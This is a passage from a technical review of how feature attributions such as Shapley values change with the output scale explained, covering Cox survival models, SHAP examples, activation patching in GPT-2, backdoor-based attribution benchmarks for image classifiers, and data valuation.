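where l(t) is any function that changes with time. The hazard is h0(t) exp(x3) exp(l(t)x1x2). Because x3 is independent of the other two features, each average in the three-way effect is a product of a factor for x3 and a factor for the pair, and the eight averages combine into

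f123 = h0(t) × (exp(x3) − C) × [exp(l(t)x1x2) − B1 − B2 + A].

C is the average of exp(x3). A is the average of exp(l(t)x1x2) over x1 and x2, B1 is its average with x1 fixed, and B2 is its average with x2 fixed. The bracket changes with l(t), so the hazard has a time-dependent interaction among all three features, even though G has no three-way term.

As a numerical example, suppose the features are independent standard normals, the baseline hazard is constant, and a person has x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1. The table compares a time when l is 0.25 with a later time when l is 0.5. The hazard columns are in units of the baseline hazard.

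| Pure effect | Log-hazard, l = 0.25 | Log-hazard, l = 0.5 | Hazard, l = 0.25 | Hazard, l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.80 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| x2 and x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

Only the interaction between x1 and x2 changes with time on the log-hazard scale, but all seven effects change on the hazard scale. x1 acquires an effect of its own because an extreme value of x1 makes l(t)x1x2 vary more widely across the population, and the average of an exponential rises with the spread of its exponent. The row for x3 goes beyond the corollary, which covers only sets contained in Z or containing it. The set {x3} is neither, but its pure effect, h0(t) × A × (exp(x3) − C), changes with time because A does.

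A constant effect can also look time-dependent without an interaction in G. Suppose that G is 0.4x1 log(t + 1) − 0.8x2 − 0.6x3, again with standard normal features. By the product formula for the hazard, the pure effect of x2 contains the average of exp(0.4x1 log(t + 1)), which is exp(0.08 log²(t + 1)). That factor is 1 at the start and 4.3 at t = 70. The pure effect of x2 on the hazard therefore more than quadruples, although x2 has a constant hazard ratio and does not interact with x1 on the log-hazard.

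Even if every component of G is constant over time, effects on the hazard scale can change, because every pure effect on that scale contains the baseline hazard h0(t) as a factor. Langbein and colleagues note in a footnote that constant effects stay constant on the hazard scale only if the baseline hazard is constant. They add that one number can then summarise each curve, much as a hazard ratio does in a Cox model.

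On the survival scale, an effect can be constant over time only if it is zero. Everyone is alive at time zero, so S(0|x) = 1 for every person and every pure effect starts at zero. Any effect that is nonzero at a later time must therefore have changed. D* on this scale contains every feature set that has an effect, so it no longer separates time-dependent effects from constant nonzero ones. This argument also gives a firmer basis for the survival half of Corollary 3.4, which Langbein and colleagues derive from the fact that survival is a monotone transformation of the hazard. The same step left a gap in their proof of Proposition 3.5.

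### The ten simulated risk scores

Langbein and colleagues checked the theorems on ten risk scores, simulating 1,000 observations for each, with follow-up to t = 70. Scenario 1 is the simulated Cox model described earlier, with three independent normal features. The other nine keep its features, baseline hazard and single-feature coefficients (0.4, −0.8 and −0.6). Scenarios 2 to 5 are also linear in the features and add a time-dependent effect of x1, a constant interaction, both of these, or a time-dependent interaction. Scenarios 6 to 10 repeat the first five with curved effects, using x1² and a flattened S-curve in x2. Each time-dependent effect is multiplied by log(t + 1). The stated interaction coefficients are −0.5 for x1 with x2 and 0.2 for x1 with x3. The plots show attributions up to pairwise interactions for the same person as before (x1 = −1.265 and x3 = −0.644), calculated from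 the true functions without a fitted model.

On the log-hazard scale, the curves for scenario 9 correctly separate the time-dependent effect from the constant ones. The formula has a time-dependent effect of x1 and constant interactions, and only the curve for x1 changes with time. In scenario 10, the effect of x1 alone is a constant 0.4x1², and the time factor is in the interaction, 0.2x1x3² log(t + 1). The curve for x1 still changes with time, as Theorem 3.3 allows. Its pure effect is 0.4(x1² − 1) + 0.2x1 log(t + 1), which for this person falls from +0.24 at the start to −0.84 at t = 70. A term that is constant in the formula therefore gets an attribution that changes sign, even though the model is additive on this scale. The main text of the paper describes this correctly, but an appendix states that in scenario 10 only the interaction depends on time. That contradicts both the theorem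 and the appendix's own numbers, in which the average attribution of x1 over time is −0.29, compared with 0.07 in scenario 8, which is identical except for the time factor.

Effects that are constant in the formula vary with time on the hazard and survival scales, for example in scenario 4 (hazard) and scenario 8 (survival).

The hazard curves for some of the curved scenarios should be read with caution, because the population average hazard can be infinite. If X is standard normal, the average of exp(aX²) is infinite when a is at least one half. In scenario 7 the exponent contains 0.4x1² log(t + 1), so the average hazard is infinite from about t = 2.5. The plotted curves are finite because they average over 1,000 simulated people, but a few people with extreme values of x1 largely determine them. The log-hazard and survival curves do not have this problem.

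### Fitted models and changes of sign

Langbein and colleagues then fitted two models to 800 of the 1,000 observations in each scenario and tested them on the other 200. The models were a Cox model without interactions and a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees and can represent curves and interactions. In scenario 8, which has both curves and interactions, the boosting model reached a C-index of 0.70 and the Cox model 0.66. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of people whom a model ranks in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The boosting model's attribution curves for survival also resembled the true ones. It had the higher C-index in every scenario except the first two, where the true log-hazard is linear without interactions.

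The boosting model was trained with the Cox loss, so, like the Cox model, it gives each person a single risk score that does not depend on time. Neither model can represent a hazard ratio that changes over time. Their attribution curves for survival still vary with time in all ten scenarios, entirely because of the transformation. A time-varying attribution curve for survival is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a time-dependent effect.

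A change in an attribution's sign might seem better evidence of a time-dependent effect than a change in its size. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), who introduced Shapley values for whole survival curves in *SurvSHAP(t)*, report that the method can detect features with time-dependent effects. One of their measures is the share of people for whom a feature's attribution is positive for at least a set fraction of the follow-up and negative for at least the same fraction. They expect this share to be larger for features with time-dependent effects than for features with constant ones.

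A constant hazard ratio can produce such sign changes too. Suppose that a Cox model has one feature with the values −1, 0 and 1, all equally common, and that each step up doubles the hazard. If a person with the middle value has survival probability y, the other two groups have √y and y². The attribution for the middle person is

y − (√y + y + y²)/3.

This is +0.014 when y is 0.5 and −0.042 when y is 0.1, and it crosses zero at y = 0.38. With a constant baseline hazard and follow-up until y falls to 0.135, the attribution is positive for 48% of the time and negative for 52%. A third of the population would count as having an effect that changes sign. On the log-hazard scale, their attribution is always zero because they have exactly the average value. Krzyziński and colleagues' measure can still rank features, since an effect that truly reverses should change sign for more people, but a value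 above zero does not establish a time-dependent effect on the hazard.

### Dependent features

So far the features have been independent, which makes the marginal and conditional reference distributions equivalent. Theorem 3.6 covers a feature xj that does not appear in G but depends statistically on a feature xk with a time-dependent effect. On the log-hazard scale,

- with the marginal reference, fj(t|x) = 0 for every person and every time;
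- with the conditional reference, fj(t|x) is not zero everywhere, and it can change with time.

The marginal half of the theorem holds on every scale because fixing a feature that a function ignores cannot change the function's average. The conditional half holds because knowing xj changes the expected value of xk, but this requires a slightly stronger assumption than the theorem states. If xj were informative only about the spread of xk, not its mean, and xk had a linear effect, the pure effect of xj would still be zero.

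Langbein and colleagues illustrate the theorem with G = 0.8x1 log(t + 1) − 0.4x2 and a third feature, x3, that is not in the formula but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The marginal decomposition assigns no effect to x3, but the conditional one assigns it a time-dependent effect. For normal features this effect is 0.8 × 0.9 × x3 × log(t + 1), which for the person in the plots reaches −1.98 at t = 70, compared with −4.31 for x1. The interaction between x1 and x3 is then +1.98, because x3 adds no information once x1 is known. Splitting this interaction equally between the two features leaves x3 with a Shapley value of −0.99, even though the log-hazard does not depend on x3.

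The marginal reference keeps ignored features at zero, but correlation can still make constant effects look time-dependent. Langbein and colleagues repeated the ten scenarios with pairwise correlations of up to 0.9, using the marginal reference and the log-hazard. The scenarios without interactions hardly changed. In scenario 5, where the product x1x3 has a time-dependent coefficient, the average attribution of x1 over time moved from −0.62 to +1.78. The cause is the base value. The average of x1x3 is zero for independent features but equals the correlation, ρ, otherwise. If b is the coefficient of the interaction, the base value contains bρ log(t + 1), and subtracting it leaves x1 with the pure effect 0.4x1 − bρ log(t + 1). Centring the features does not help here, so Theorem 3.2 really does need independence. (The published numbers imply that b was about −0.9 in the linear scenarios and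 not 0.2 as stated. In scenario 3 with independent features, a coefficient of 0.2 would give this person an interaction of +0.16, while the reported value is −0.72.)

The choice of reference matters even more when doctors measure the same feature repeatedly, because successive measurements are usually correlated. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) attributes survival predictions to each feature at each time of measurement. The paper applies this method to Dynamic-DeepHit, a neural network, trained on 312 patients with a chronic liver disease. With the marginal reference, nearly all the credit went to the last measurement, and with the conditional reference more of it went to earlier ones. By the logic of Theorem 3.6, the earlier measurements would receive conditional credit simply for predicting the last one, even if the network ignored them, so the second result does not show that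 the network used them. Tests on synthetic data with known Shapley values were also inconclusive. The conditional version had half the marginal version's error for one network (0.0032 against 0.0064) and twice its error for Dynamic-DeepHit (0.0273 against 0.0135).

### Assumptions and later extensions

The theorems assume multiplicative hazards, meaning a hazard of the form h0(t) exp(G(t|x)). G may change with time in any way, so every positive hazard can be written in this form. The assumption excludes models such as random survival forests, whose cumulative hazard rises in steps. Between steps the hazard is zero, so it has no logarithm. Langbein and colleagues also exclude competing risks, where a person can have one of several kinds of event.

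Later work has extended the attributions to new settings without disputing the theorems. A supplement to *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) adapts SurvSHAP(t) to competing risks by explaining the probability that a particular kind of event has happened by time t. That probability depends on the hazards of all the competing events, since a patient who dies of heart disease can no longer die of cancer. So a feature that affects only the hazard of heart disease will also receive an attribution for cancer deaths, and that attribution will change with time.

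*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) mainly explains the expected survival time up to a fixed horizon, which is the area under the survival curve up to that point. Because Shapley values are linear in the model output, each feature's attribution is the area under its attribution curve for survival. This removes the question of how an effect changes over the prediction period, but the total still includes the induced interactions.

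Some of the researchers who developed SurvFD have since generalised it to any output that is a curve over time. In *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs*, Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026) object that SurvSHAP(t) and related methods explain each time point in isolation. They pass the effects through a kernel, a function K(t, s) that determines how much the effect at time s counts towards the explanation at time t. Explaining each time point separately is the special case in which only s = t counts. The kernel can smooth out noise, but it can also create time patterns. In a simulated market, a symmetric kernel made a price shock appear to have an effect before it happened, and in a simulated three-day course of medication, a periodic kernel made a one-off event appear to recur every day. They recommend choosing the kernel to fit the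 question, for example one that gives no weight to later times when explaining the effects of events. None of their experiments involves survival data. There, a kernel would be another source of apparent time dependence, in addition to the scale and the baseline hazard.

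## How far attributions on different scales disagree

The invented patient's mutation and tumour stage swap ranks between the log-hazard and the hazard, but only by small margins. The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* shows a much larger reversal. Anyone can recompute such results, so people who disagree about which scale to explain do not dispute them.

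### A rare feature with a huge effect

The example uses a made-up classifier with four features, A to D, and a reference population of 500 rows of random standard normal values. The classifier's log-odds start at 0, increase by 1 if A is above 0, and increase by 100 if B is above 1.5. C and D have no effect. In the row to be explained, A and B are both 0, so the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.5.

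| Quantity explained | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −0.506 | −6.000 |
| Probability | −0.113 | −0.027 |

B's attribution is twelve times as large as A's on the log-odds scale, but A's is four times as large as B's on the probability scale.

The effects add up on the log-odds scale, so each attribution is minus the average boost that the row misses. B gives a boost of 100 to 30 of the 500 rows, an average of 6, and A gives a boost of 1 to 253 rows, an average of 0.506. (SHAP's commentary puts the threshold for B at 2, but the code uses 1.5. With a threshold of 2, only about 2% of rows would get the boost, and B's attribution would be near −2.3.)

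On the probability scale, A's boost raises 0.5 to 0.731. B's boost of 100 raises the probability to 1, a gain of 0.5 for rows without A's boost and 0.269 for rows with it. If A and B are independent, the average probability is 0.640 when neither is known, 0.530 when only A is known and 0.617 when only B is known. The two-feature Shapley formula turns these averages and the prediction of 0.5 into the values in the table. B now ranks below A because its boost is still rare but can add at most 0.5 to the probability.

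The size of B's lead over A on the log-odds scale depends on differences that barely change the probability. A boost of 8.4 would make their log-odds attributions equal and would already bring the probability to 0.9998. Raising the boost from 8.4 to 100 multiplies B's log-odds attribution by twelve but leaves its probability attribution practically unchanged.

Feature rankings over a whole dataset can also differ. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) includes two summary plots for the same model, one in log-odds and one in probability, that rank the important features differently. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probability attributions are rescaled log-odds attributions, not Shapley values of the probability. If the rescaling multiplies all of a person's attributions by one factor, it can change how much that person counts in the overall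 ranking but not the order of features for that person.

### Credit for being average

In a linear model, a feature at its mean has a log-odds attribution of zero. Its attribution on the probability scale is usually not zero, which is how attributions on the two scales come to differ in sign. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) derive formulas for two independent, normally distributed features in a probit or logistic model. They rescale the features so that both means are 0 and both coefficients are 1. The score is then s = β0 + x1 + x2, and the probit probability is Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

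The derivation needs the average of Φ(s) when s itself varies. Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below s. If s is normal with mean m and variance w, then Z − s is normal with mean −m and variance 1 + w, so the average of Φ(s) is Φ(m/√(1 + w)). Writing σ1 and σ2 for the standard deviations of the features, the value function is

- v(∅) = Φ(β0/√(1 + σ1² + σ2²))
- v({1}) = Φ((β0 + x1)/√(1 + σ2²))
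- v({2}) = Φ((β0 + x2)/√(1 + σ1²))
- v({1,2}) = Φ(β0 + x1 + x2).

For a logistic model, Kumar and Chandran approximate the logistic curve with Φ(s/1.6). This replaces the 1 under each root with 8/π (about 2.55) and divides the last score by 1.6.

Take a probit model with an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and a person with both features exactly at their means. On the scale of the score, both attributions are zero. The average probability is 0.658 when nothing is known, 0.760 when only feature 1 is known and 0.673 when only feature 2 is known, and the prediction is 0.841. The Shapley values are therefore

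- feature 1: ½(0.760 − 0.658) + ½(0.841 − 0.673) = 0.135
- feature 2: ½(0.673 − 0.658) + ½(0.841 − 0.760) = 0.048.

These values are positive because fixing a feature also removes uncertainty. Before feature 1 is known, the score varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 2.24. Learning that feature 1 is at its mean leaves the centre at 1 but cuts the standard deviation to 1. This reduction raises the average probability because the probability curve flattens out above 0.5. Increasing the score from 1 by two points would raise the probability by 0.16, while decreasing it by two points would lower the probability by 0.68. Feature 1 has a larger attribution than feature 2 because it varies more.

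The induced interaction is not what makes feature 1 positive. Its pure effect is already 0.102, and its half of the interaction adds 0.033.

If feature 1 is slightly below its mean, its attributions on the two scales can have opposite signs. At x1 = −0.2 and x2 = 0, its attribution is −0.2 on the score scale and +0.086 on the probability scale. The probability attribution stays positive until x1 falls to about −0.50, a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. With a negative intercept the pattern is mirrored, and features at their means get negative attributions on the probability scale. With an intercept of zero, the score is centred on the curve's point of symmetry, so the attributions at the mean are zero on both scales.

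Hazards behave in the same way, except that the direction is always the same, because variation in the log-hazard can only raise the average hazard. In the Cox model that Langbein and colleagues simulated, a person with average values of all three features has a hazard of 0.030, while the population average is 0.054. This person's log-hazard attributions are all zero, but the hazard attributions are all negative and sum to −0.024.

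### How often signs and rankings differ

Kumar and Chandran also attribute a third output, a hypothetical lender's decision, which is 1 (accept) if the applicant's probability is at least 0.5 and 0 (reject) otherwise. They simulated a million applicants at each of several settings of a logistic model and counted how often the three sets of attributions disagreed. The table gives the results for an average log-odds of 0. Attributions disagree in sign if those for at least one of the two features have opposite signs. The top feature is the one with the larger attribution, ignoring sign.

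| Disagreement | Standard deviations 0.02 and 0.01 | Standard deviations 2 and 1 | Standard deviations 200 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, log-odds and probability | 0.00% | 6.45% | 21.34% |
| Sign, probability and decision | 21.63% | 17.51% | 0.30% |
| Sign, log-odds and decision | 21.63% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| Top feature, log-odds and probability | 0.00% | 3.53% | 6.95% |
| Top feature, probability and decision | 6.94% | 3.42% | 0.00% |
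| Top feature, log-odds and decision | 6.95% | 6.95% | 6.95% |

When the log-odds vary very little, all applicants fall on a short, almost straight stretch of the logistic curve, so probability attributions agree with log-odds attributions. When the log-odds vary enormously, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so probability attributions agree with those for the decision. Raising the average log-odds to 1, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, increases the disagreement between log-odds and probability attributions to 10.71% for signs and 5.53% for the top feature. These percentages apply only to two independent normal features, one of which matters twice as much as the other. The effect of spread should apply much more widely, since it only requires a smooth curve.

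Unlike the probability, the decision can change abruptly between two applicants with almost identical data. If they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1. The Shapley formula splits this jump equally between the two features, so both attributions rise by 0.5.

The top feature can change because, when two features have equal log-odds attributions, the one that varies more gets a larger attribution for the probability and the decision. Suppose the intercept is zero, both features equal 0.1, feature 1 varies widely and feature 2 almost always stays within 0.1 of zero. The log-odds attributions are equal. But a lender who knows only feature 1 can be nearly sure of accepting the applicant, because feature 2 is very unlikely to cancel it out, while one who knows only feature 2 has learned almost nothing about the decision. If features 1 and 2 have standard deviations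 of 2 and 1, feature 2 must be 1.36 times as large as feature 1 to get the same attribution for a logistic probability, and twice as large for the decision.

The same pattern appears in Kumar and Chandran's figures for each feature's overall importance across applicants. When features 1 and 2 have standard deviations of 2 and 1, feature 1 is twice as important as feature 2 for the log-odds, 2.19 times as important for the probability and 2.28 times for the decision. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratios are 5, 6.41 and 6.26. Feature 1 ranks first in every case, but its importance relative to feature 2 is up to 28% greater for the probability or decision than for the log-odds.

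### Patching a language model

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same choice of scale. A language model is in effect a classifier that chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, so it too has logits and softmax probabilities. Activation patching is a way to find out which internal components matter for an answer. It takes three runs:

1. The model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its internal activations.
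2. The model processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with the stored one.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Paris", that component carries relevant information. The patching effect is the change in some measure of the answer between the second run and the third. People use patching effects to rank contributions, as they do additive attributions, but patching effects need not sum to the total change.

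*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two measures on 145 pairs of factual prompts: the probability of the correct answer and the logit difference, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, which process each token separately, in groups of five. Earlier work by others had suggested that the model recalls a fact at the last token of the subject's name. To test how strongly the patching effects are concentrated at that token under each measure, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects there over all layers and divided by the corresponding sum for the tokens in the middle of the name.

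| Method of corruption | Ratio, probability | Ratio, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With replacement, the last token leads on both scales, but by much more on the probability scale. With noise, the middle tokens have the larger total on the logit scale.

Probability is a curved function of log-odds, which would produce a difference in this direction. If "Paris" has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run, a patch that adds 1 to its log-odds raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points, and a patch that adds 3 raises it by 15.9. The second patch's effect is three times the first's in log-odds but more than nine times in probability, so measuring in probability gives the strongest components a larger share of the credit. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of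 scale, because the two measures also compare "Paris" with different alternatives. The logit difference is the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, while the probability of "Paris" depends on every other token in the vocabulary.

Measuring effects in probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer, which is partly why Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. They tested the smaller GPT-2 on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that push the model away from the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. After corruption by replacement, the correct name had an average probability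 of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and missed the cut-off of −0.027, but they detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

At a probability of 0.03, adding 1 to the log-odds raises the probability by 0.048, above the upper cut-off of 0.033. Subtracting 1 lowers it by 0.019, not enough to reach the lower cut-off. So if two heads had these equal and opposite effects on the log-odds, only the helpful one would count as important. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and measuring effects in probability revealed neither of the harmful heads.

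The logit and probability scales can lead to the same conclusion. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used both to study how newer models answer multiple-choice questions. They projected the model's internal state at each layer onto its vocabulary to see how strongly the model favoured each answer at that point. In Olmo 7B Instruct, layers 26 and 29 produced the largest increases for the chosen answer on both scales.

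### Image classifiers with a planted answer

The comparisons so far measure disagreement but not accuracy. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests accuracy using image classifiers trained on data in which some pictures carry a trigger, such as a watermark, and a false label. The trained classifier assigns the false label to any picture with the trigger, so a good attribution for that label should highlight the trigger's pixels.

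Yang and colleagues scored the attributions in two ways. They measured the share of the trigger that the highlighted pixels covered, and they replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the clean picture to see whether the classifier still chose the false label. The better output to explain depended on the attribution method:

- Methods based on class activation maps, which weight the coarse feature maps inside the network, tended to do better with probabilities.
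- Integration-based methods, which add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, did better with logits.
- Gradient-based methods, which use the sensitivity of the output to each pixel, gave mixed results on the replacement test but located the trigger better with logits.

Curvature alone cannot explain the results for plain gradients. An increasing function of a single score multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same number, which leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. But a softmax probability depends on the logits of all classes. Its gradient is the probability times the difference between the gradient of the class's own logit and a weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore affects the class's logit but not its probability. Curvature can also affect integration-based methods, because the common factor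 changes along the path.

The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew from CIFAR-10 to the traffic-sign set GTSRB to ImageNet. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which spreads probability over more classes. The evidence for that explanation is thin, since the datasets also differ in image size and content, and a confident classifier can give one class a probability near 1 however many classes there are.

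### Valuing training data

In data valuation, the players in the Shapley formula are the rows of a training set, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the rows in S. A row's Shapley value can determine how much its owner is paid or whether an analyst deletes it as noise. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) changed the performance measure for two regression tasks from the mean squared error to its square root. Both measures always rank models in the same order, but the change moved many rows up or down the Shapley ranking.

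An invented example with three rows shows how this happens. The difference between the Shapley values of rows 1 and 2 is half the sum of two comparisons, one between models trained on each row alone and one between models that also have row 3:

| Rows used for training | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 16 | 4 |

Row 2 gives a squared error 19 lower than row 1 when each is used alone, but 15 higher when each is combined with row 3, so row 2 has the higher value. If we take the square root of each error first, row 2's error is 1 lower alone and 3 higher with row 3, so row 1 has the higher value. The ranking changes because the square root shrinks differences between large errors more than differences between small ones.

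This mechanism differs slightly from the one in the SHAP example. There, the analyst transforms each prediction before averaging, so changing the scale can reorder the averages, and two features are enough for a reversal. In data valuation, the analyst transforms v(S) directly. With only two rows, the difference between their Shapley values is v({1}) − v({2}), and no increasing transformation can change its sign.

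Leave-one-out valuation keeps rows in the same order under an increasing transformation of the performance measure, because it compares the performance without each row to the same number, the performance with the full dataset. Diehl and Wilson also varied the treatment of very small training sets and the relative penalty for false positives in classification. Across all datasets and all three kinds of change, between 2% and 5% of rows moved into or out of the bottom tenth, the rows an analyst might delete.

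### Real patients

Few studies measure this disagreement for survival models fitted to real patients. No published study seems to compare log-hazard and survival attributions for the same patients under the same model, and the closest comparisons all change something besides the scale.

Langbein and colleagues trained a neural network on microscope images and eight clinical features from 990 breast cancer patients. For one patient, they explained the predicted survival probability at 4.24 years and the predicted probability of death at that time. The effects on the two outputs had opposite signs, as expected, but some interactions, mainly those between parts of the images, also followed a different pattern. However, the probability of death at a given time is the drop in the survival curve at that time. Two patients with the same survival probability can have different drops, so the second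 output is a different prediction rather than a transformation of the first.

*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) used a random survival forest trained on 198 breast cancer patients, of whom 51 developed metastases. The study compared attributions for the predicted time to metastasis with those for a classification task. When the base value came from the median patient instead of the usual average, the two sets of attributions were closer for three of the four genes reported and further apart for the fourth. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the base value. This is consistent with the fact that an increasing transformation keeps the same median patient but changes which patients pull an average up or down.

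In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, Langbein and colleagues applied SurvSHAP(t) and an older method, SurvLIME, to the same two breast cancer patients. SurvLIME approximates a model near one patient by a Cox model and reports its coefficients, which are effects on the log-hazard. Except for tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes, the two methods mostly picked out different features. The difference in scale may explain some of this, but the methods could disagree even on the log-hazard scale, because a coefficient measures the effect of one more unit of a feature, whereas a Shapley value measures the effect of the patient's departure from the average.

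Applied studies tend to report attributions on only one scale. *Risk factors for prolonged respiratory support in late preterm infants* explains a Cox model on the log-hazard scale because attributions on that scale do not change with time or depend on the baseline hazard. *Interpretable machine learning models for bladder cancer overall survival prediction* uses SurvSHAP(t) to explain a boosted-tree model's cumulative hazard at different follow-up times. Neither study shows whether the other scale would have ranked its risk factors differently. Finding out would require no new patients, because a fitted Cox model already provides both the log-hazard and the survival curve for everyone in the study.

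## The case for explaining the scale on which the model adds

Some researchers prefer to explain predictions on the additive scale because a feature's attribution there does not depend on the patient's other features. The attribution for strong evidence also does not shrink when the prediction is already close to its limit.

### Attributions that do not depend on other features

In a Cox model, the log-hazard attribution of feature j is bj(xj − mean of xj) whatever order the features are added in, because there are no interactions to share on that scale. Any other weighting of the orders would therefore give the same answer as the Shapley value. Two patients with the same blood pressure get the same attribution for it, and anyone can check the number from the coefficient and the mean. *Risk factors for prolonged respiratory support in late preterm infants* approximated these values by random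 sampling, with 100 iterations per infant, although one subtraction and one multiplication would have given each value exactly.

With the marginal reference, all this holds even if the features are correlated, but with the conditional reference it fails.

Log-hazard attributions also require fewer estimates. Analysts fit a Cox model by comparing each patient who has the event with everyone still at risk at that moment, and the baseline hazard cancels out of the comparison. Survival attributions need a separate estimate of the baseline hazard, and any error in that estimate affects them. If a second hospital has a higher baseline hazard but the same hazard ratios and a similar mix of patients, only the log-hazard attributions carry over unchanged.

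Langbein and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that the log-hazard scale "uniquely reflects the ground-truth interaction structure", which assumes that the true structure is the one inside the exponential, so that features multiply the hazard. Suppose instead that feature A adds 1 to the hazard and feature B adds 2, giving hazards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for people with neither, only A, only B and both. The interaction contrast is 4 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 on the hazard scale, but log 4 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = −0.41 on the log-hazard scale, so the logarithm creates the interaction. Statisticians do use additive hazard models like this one, so the argument supports explaining each model on the scale where it adds, which is the log-hazard only for models like Cox's. Any interactions a model has on that scale, as boosted trees often do, remain in the attributions, but the transformation adds no others.

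### Saturation

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) gave an early version of the second argument in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Their method, DeepLIFT, takes the difference between a neural network's output for an input and its output for a reference input, and divides it among the features. For a network that outputs probabilities, they suggest explaining the layer just before the final transformation.

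In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the log-odds are x1 + x2 and both features are 0 in the reference, so the reference probability is 0.5. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, the probability is almost 1 and x1 receives the whole increase of 0.5. If both features are 100, the probability is also almost 1 (the paper has "0" by mistake), but each feature receives only 0.25. The attribution of x1 has halved even though its contribution to the log-odds has doubled. They consider this misleading for anyone who compares attributions between inputs.

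For classifiers with several classes, they subtract a feature's average contribution to all the logits from its contribution to each one, because raising every logit equally does not change the probabilities. An earlier paper on DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), made a similar correction to the network's weights. Even these early advocates of explaining logits therefore explained each class's logit relative to those of the other classes.

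The example assumes that log-odds of 200 represent more evidence than log-odds of 50, although no user could tell the two probabilities apart. This assumption needs defending, and there are two arguments for it in research on language models.

### Log-odds as evidence

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) studies how the language model Llama 2 suppresses a correct answer when told not to give it. The paper measures the importance of the model's components in log-odds. It notes that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires raising its logit by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed. The token's probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the combined probability of all other tokens falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

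One defence of log-odds uses Bayes' rule. If a piece of news is four times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds of the claim by four and so adds log 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds. It adds the same amount whether the probability rises from 1% to 3.9% or from 50% to 80%. The contributions of several pieces of news add up if the pieces are independent given whether the claim is true. On this reading, a contribution to the log-odds measures the strength of the evidence, while the change in probability also depends on the starting probability.

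A model's components need not behave like independent evidence. When Wang and colleagues replaced several components of Llama 2 together, the effect on the log-odds was larger than the sum of the effects of replacing each one separately. The difference was small when they replaced only a few components, particularly in the larger versions of the model.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue from how language models work. The final internal state is the sum of the components' outputs, and the logits are a linear function of that sum, apart from a normalisation step. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the difference between two logits. Adding a fixed amount to a probability is harder, because the component's output would have to depend on everything else in the sum. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability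 by 1 or by 40 percentage points, for example from 0.16% to 1.2% or from 46% to 86%.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several measures, since each adds little work, and to trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. But the logit difference can mislead when a patch simply damages the model, which tends to make all answers more equally likely. If the model had rated the wrong answer more likely, this damage raises the logit difference, just as restoring the right answer would. They therefore recommend checking the logits of the individual answers too. They prefer the logit difference only for exploratory work, where the aim is to divide credit among many components. For testing a finished hypothesis they accept plain accuracy, because what matters then is whether the model gets the answer right.

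### What the software explains

Many analysts use the additive scale without choosing it. TreeExplainer, the SHAP package's explainer for tree models, explains the raw output of the trees by default. This is the log-odds for a binary XGBoost classifier and the log-hazard relative to the baseline for an XGBoost model trained with the Cox loss. For the Cox model, XGBoost's prediction function returns the exponential of the raw output, so the attributions do not add up to the prediction the user sees. A scikit-learn random forest classifier averages probabilities over its trees, so its raw output is already a probability.

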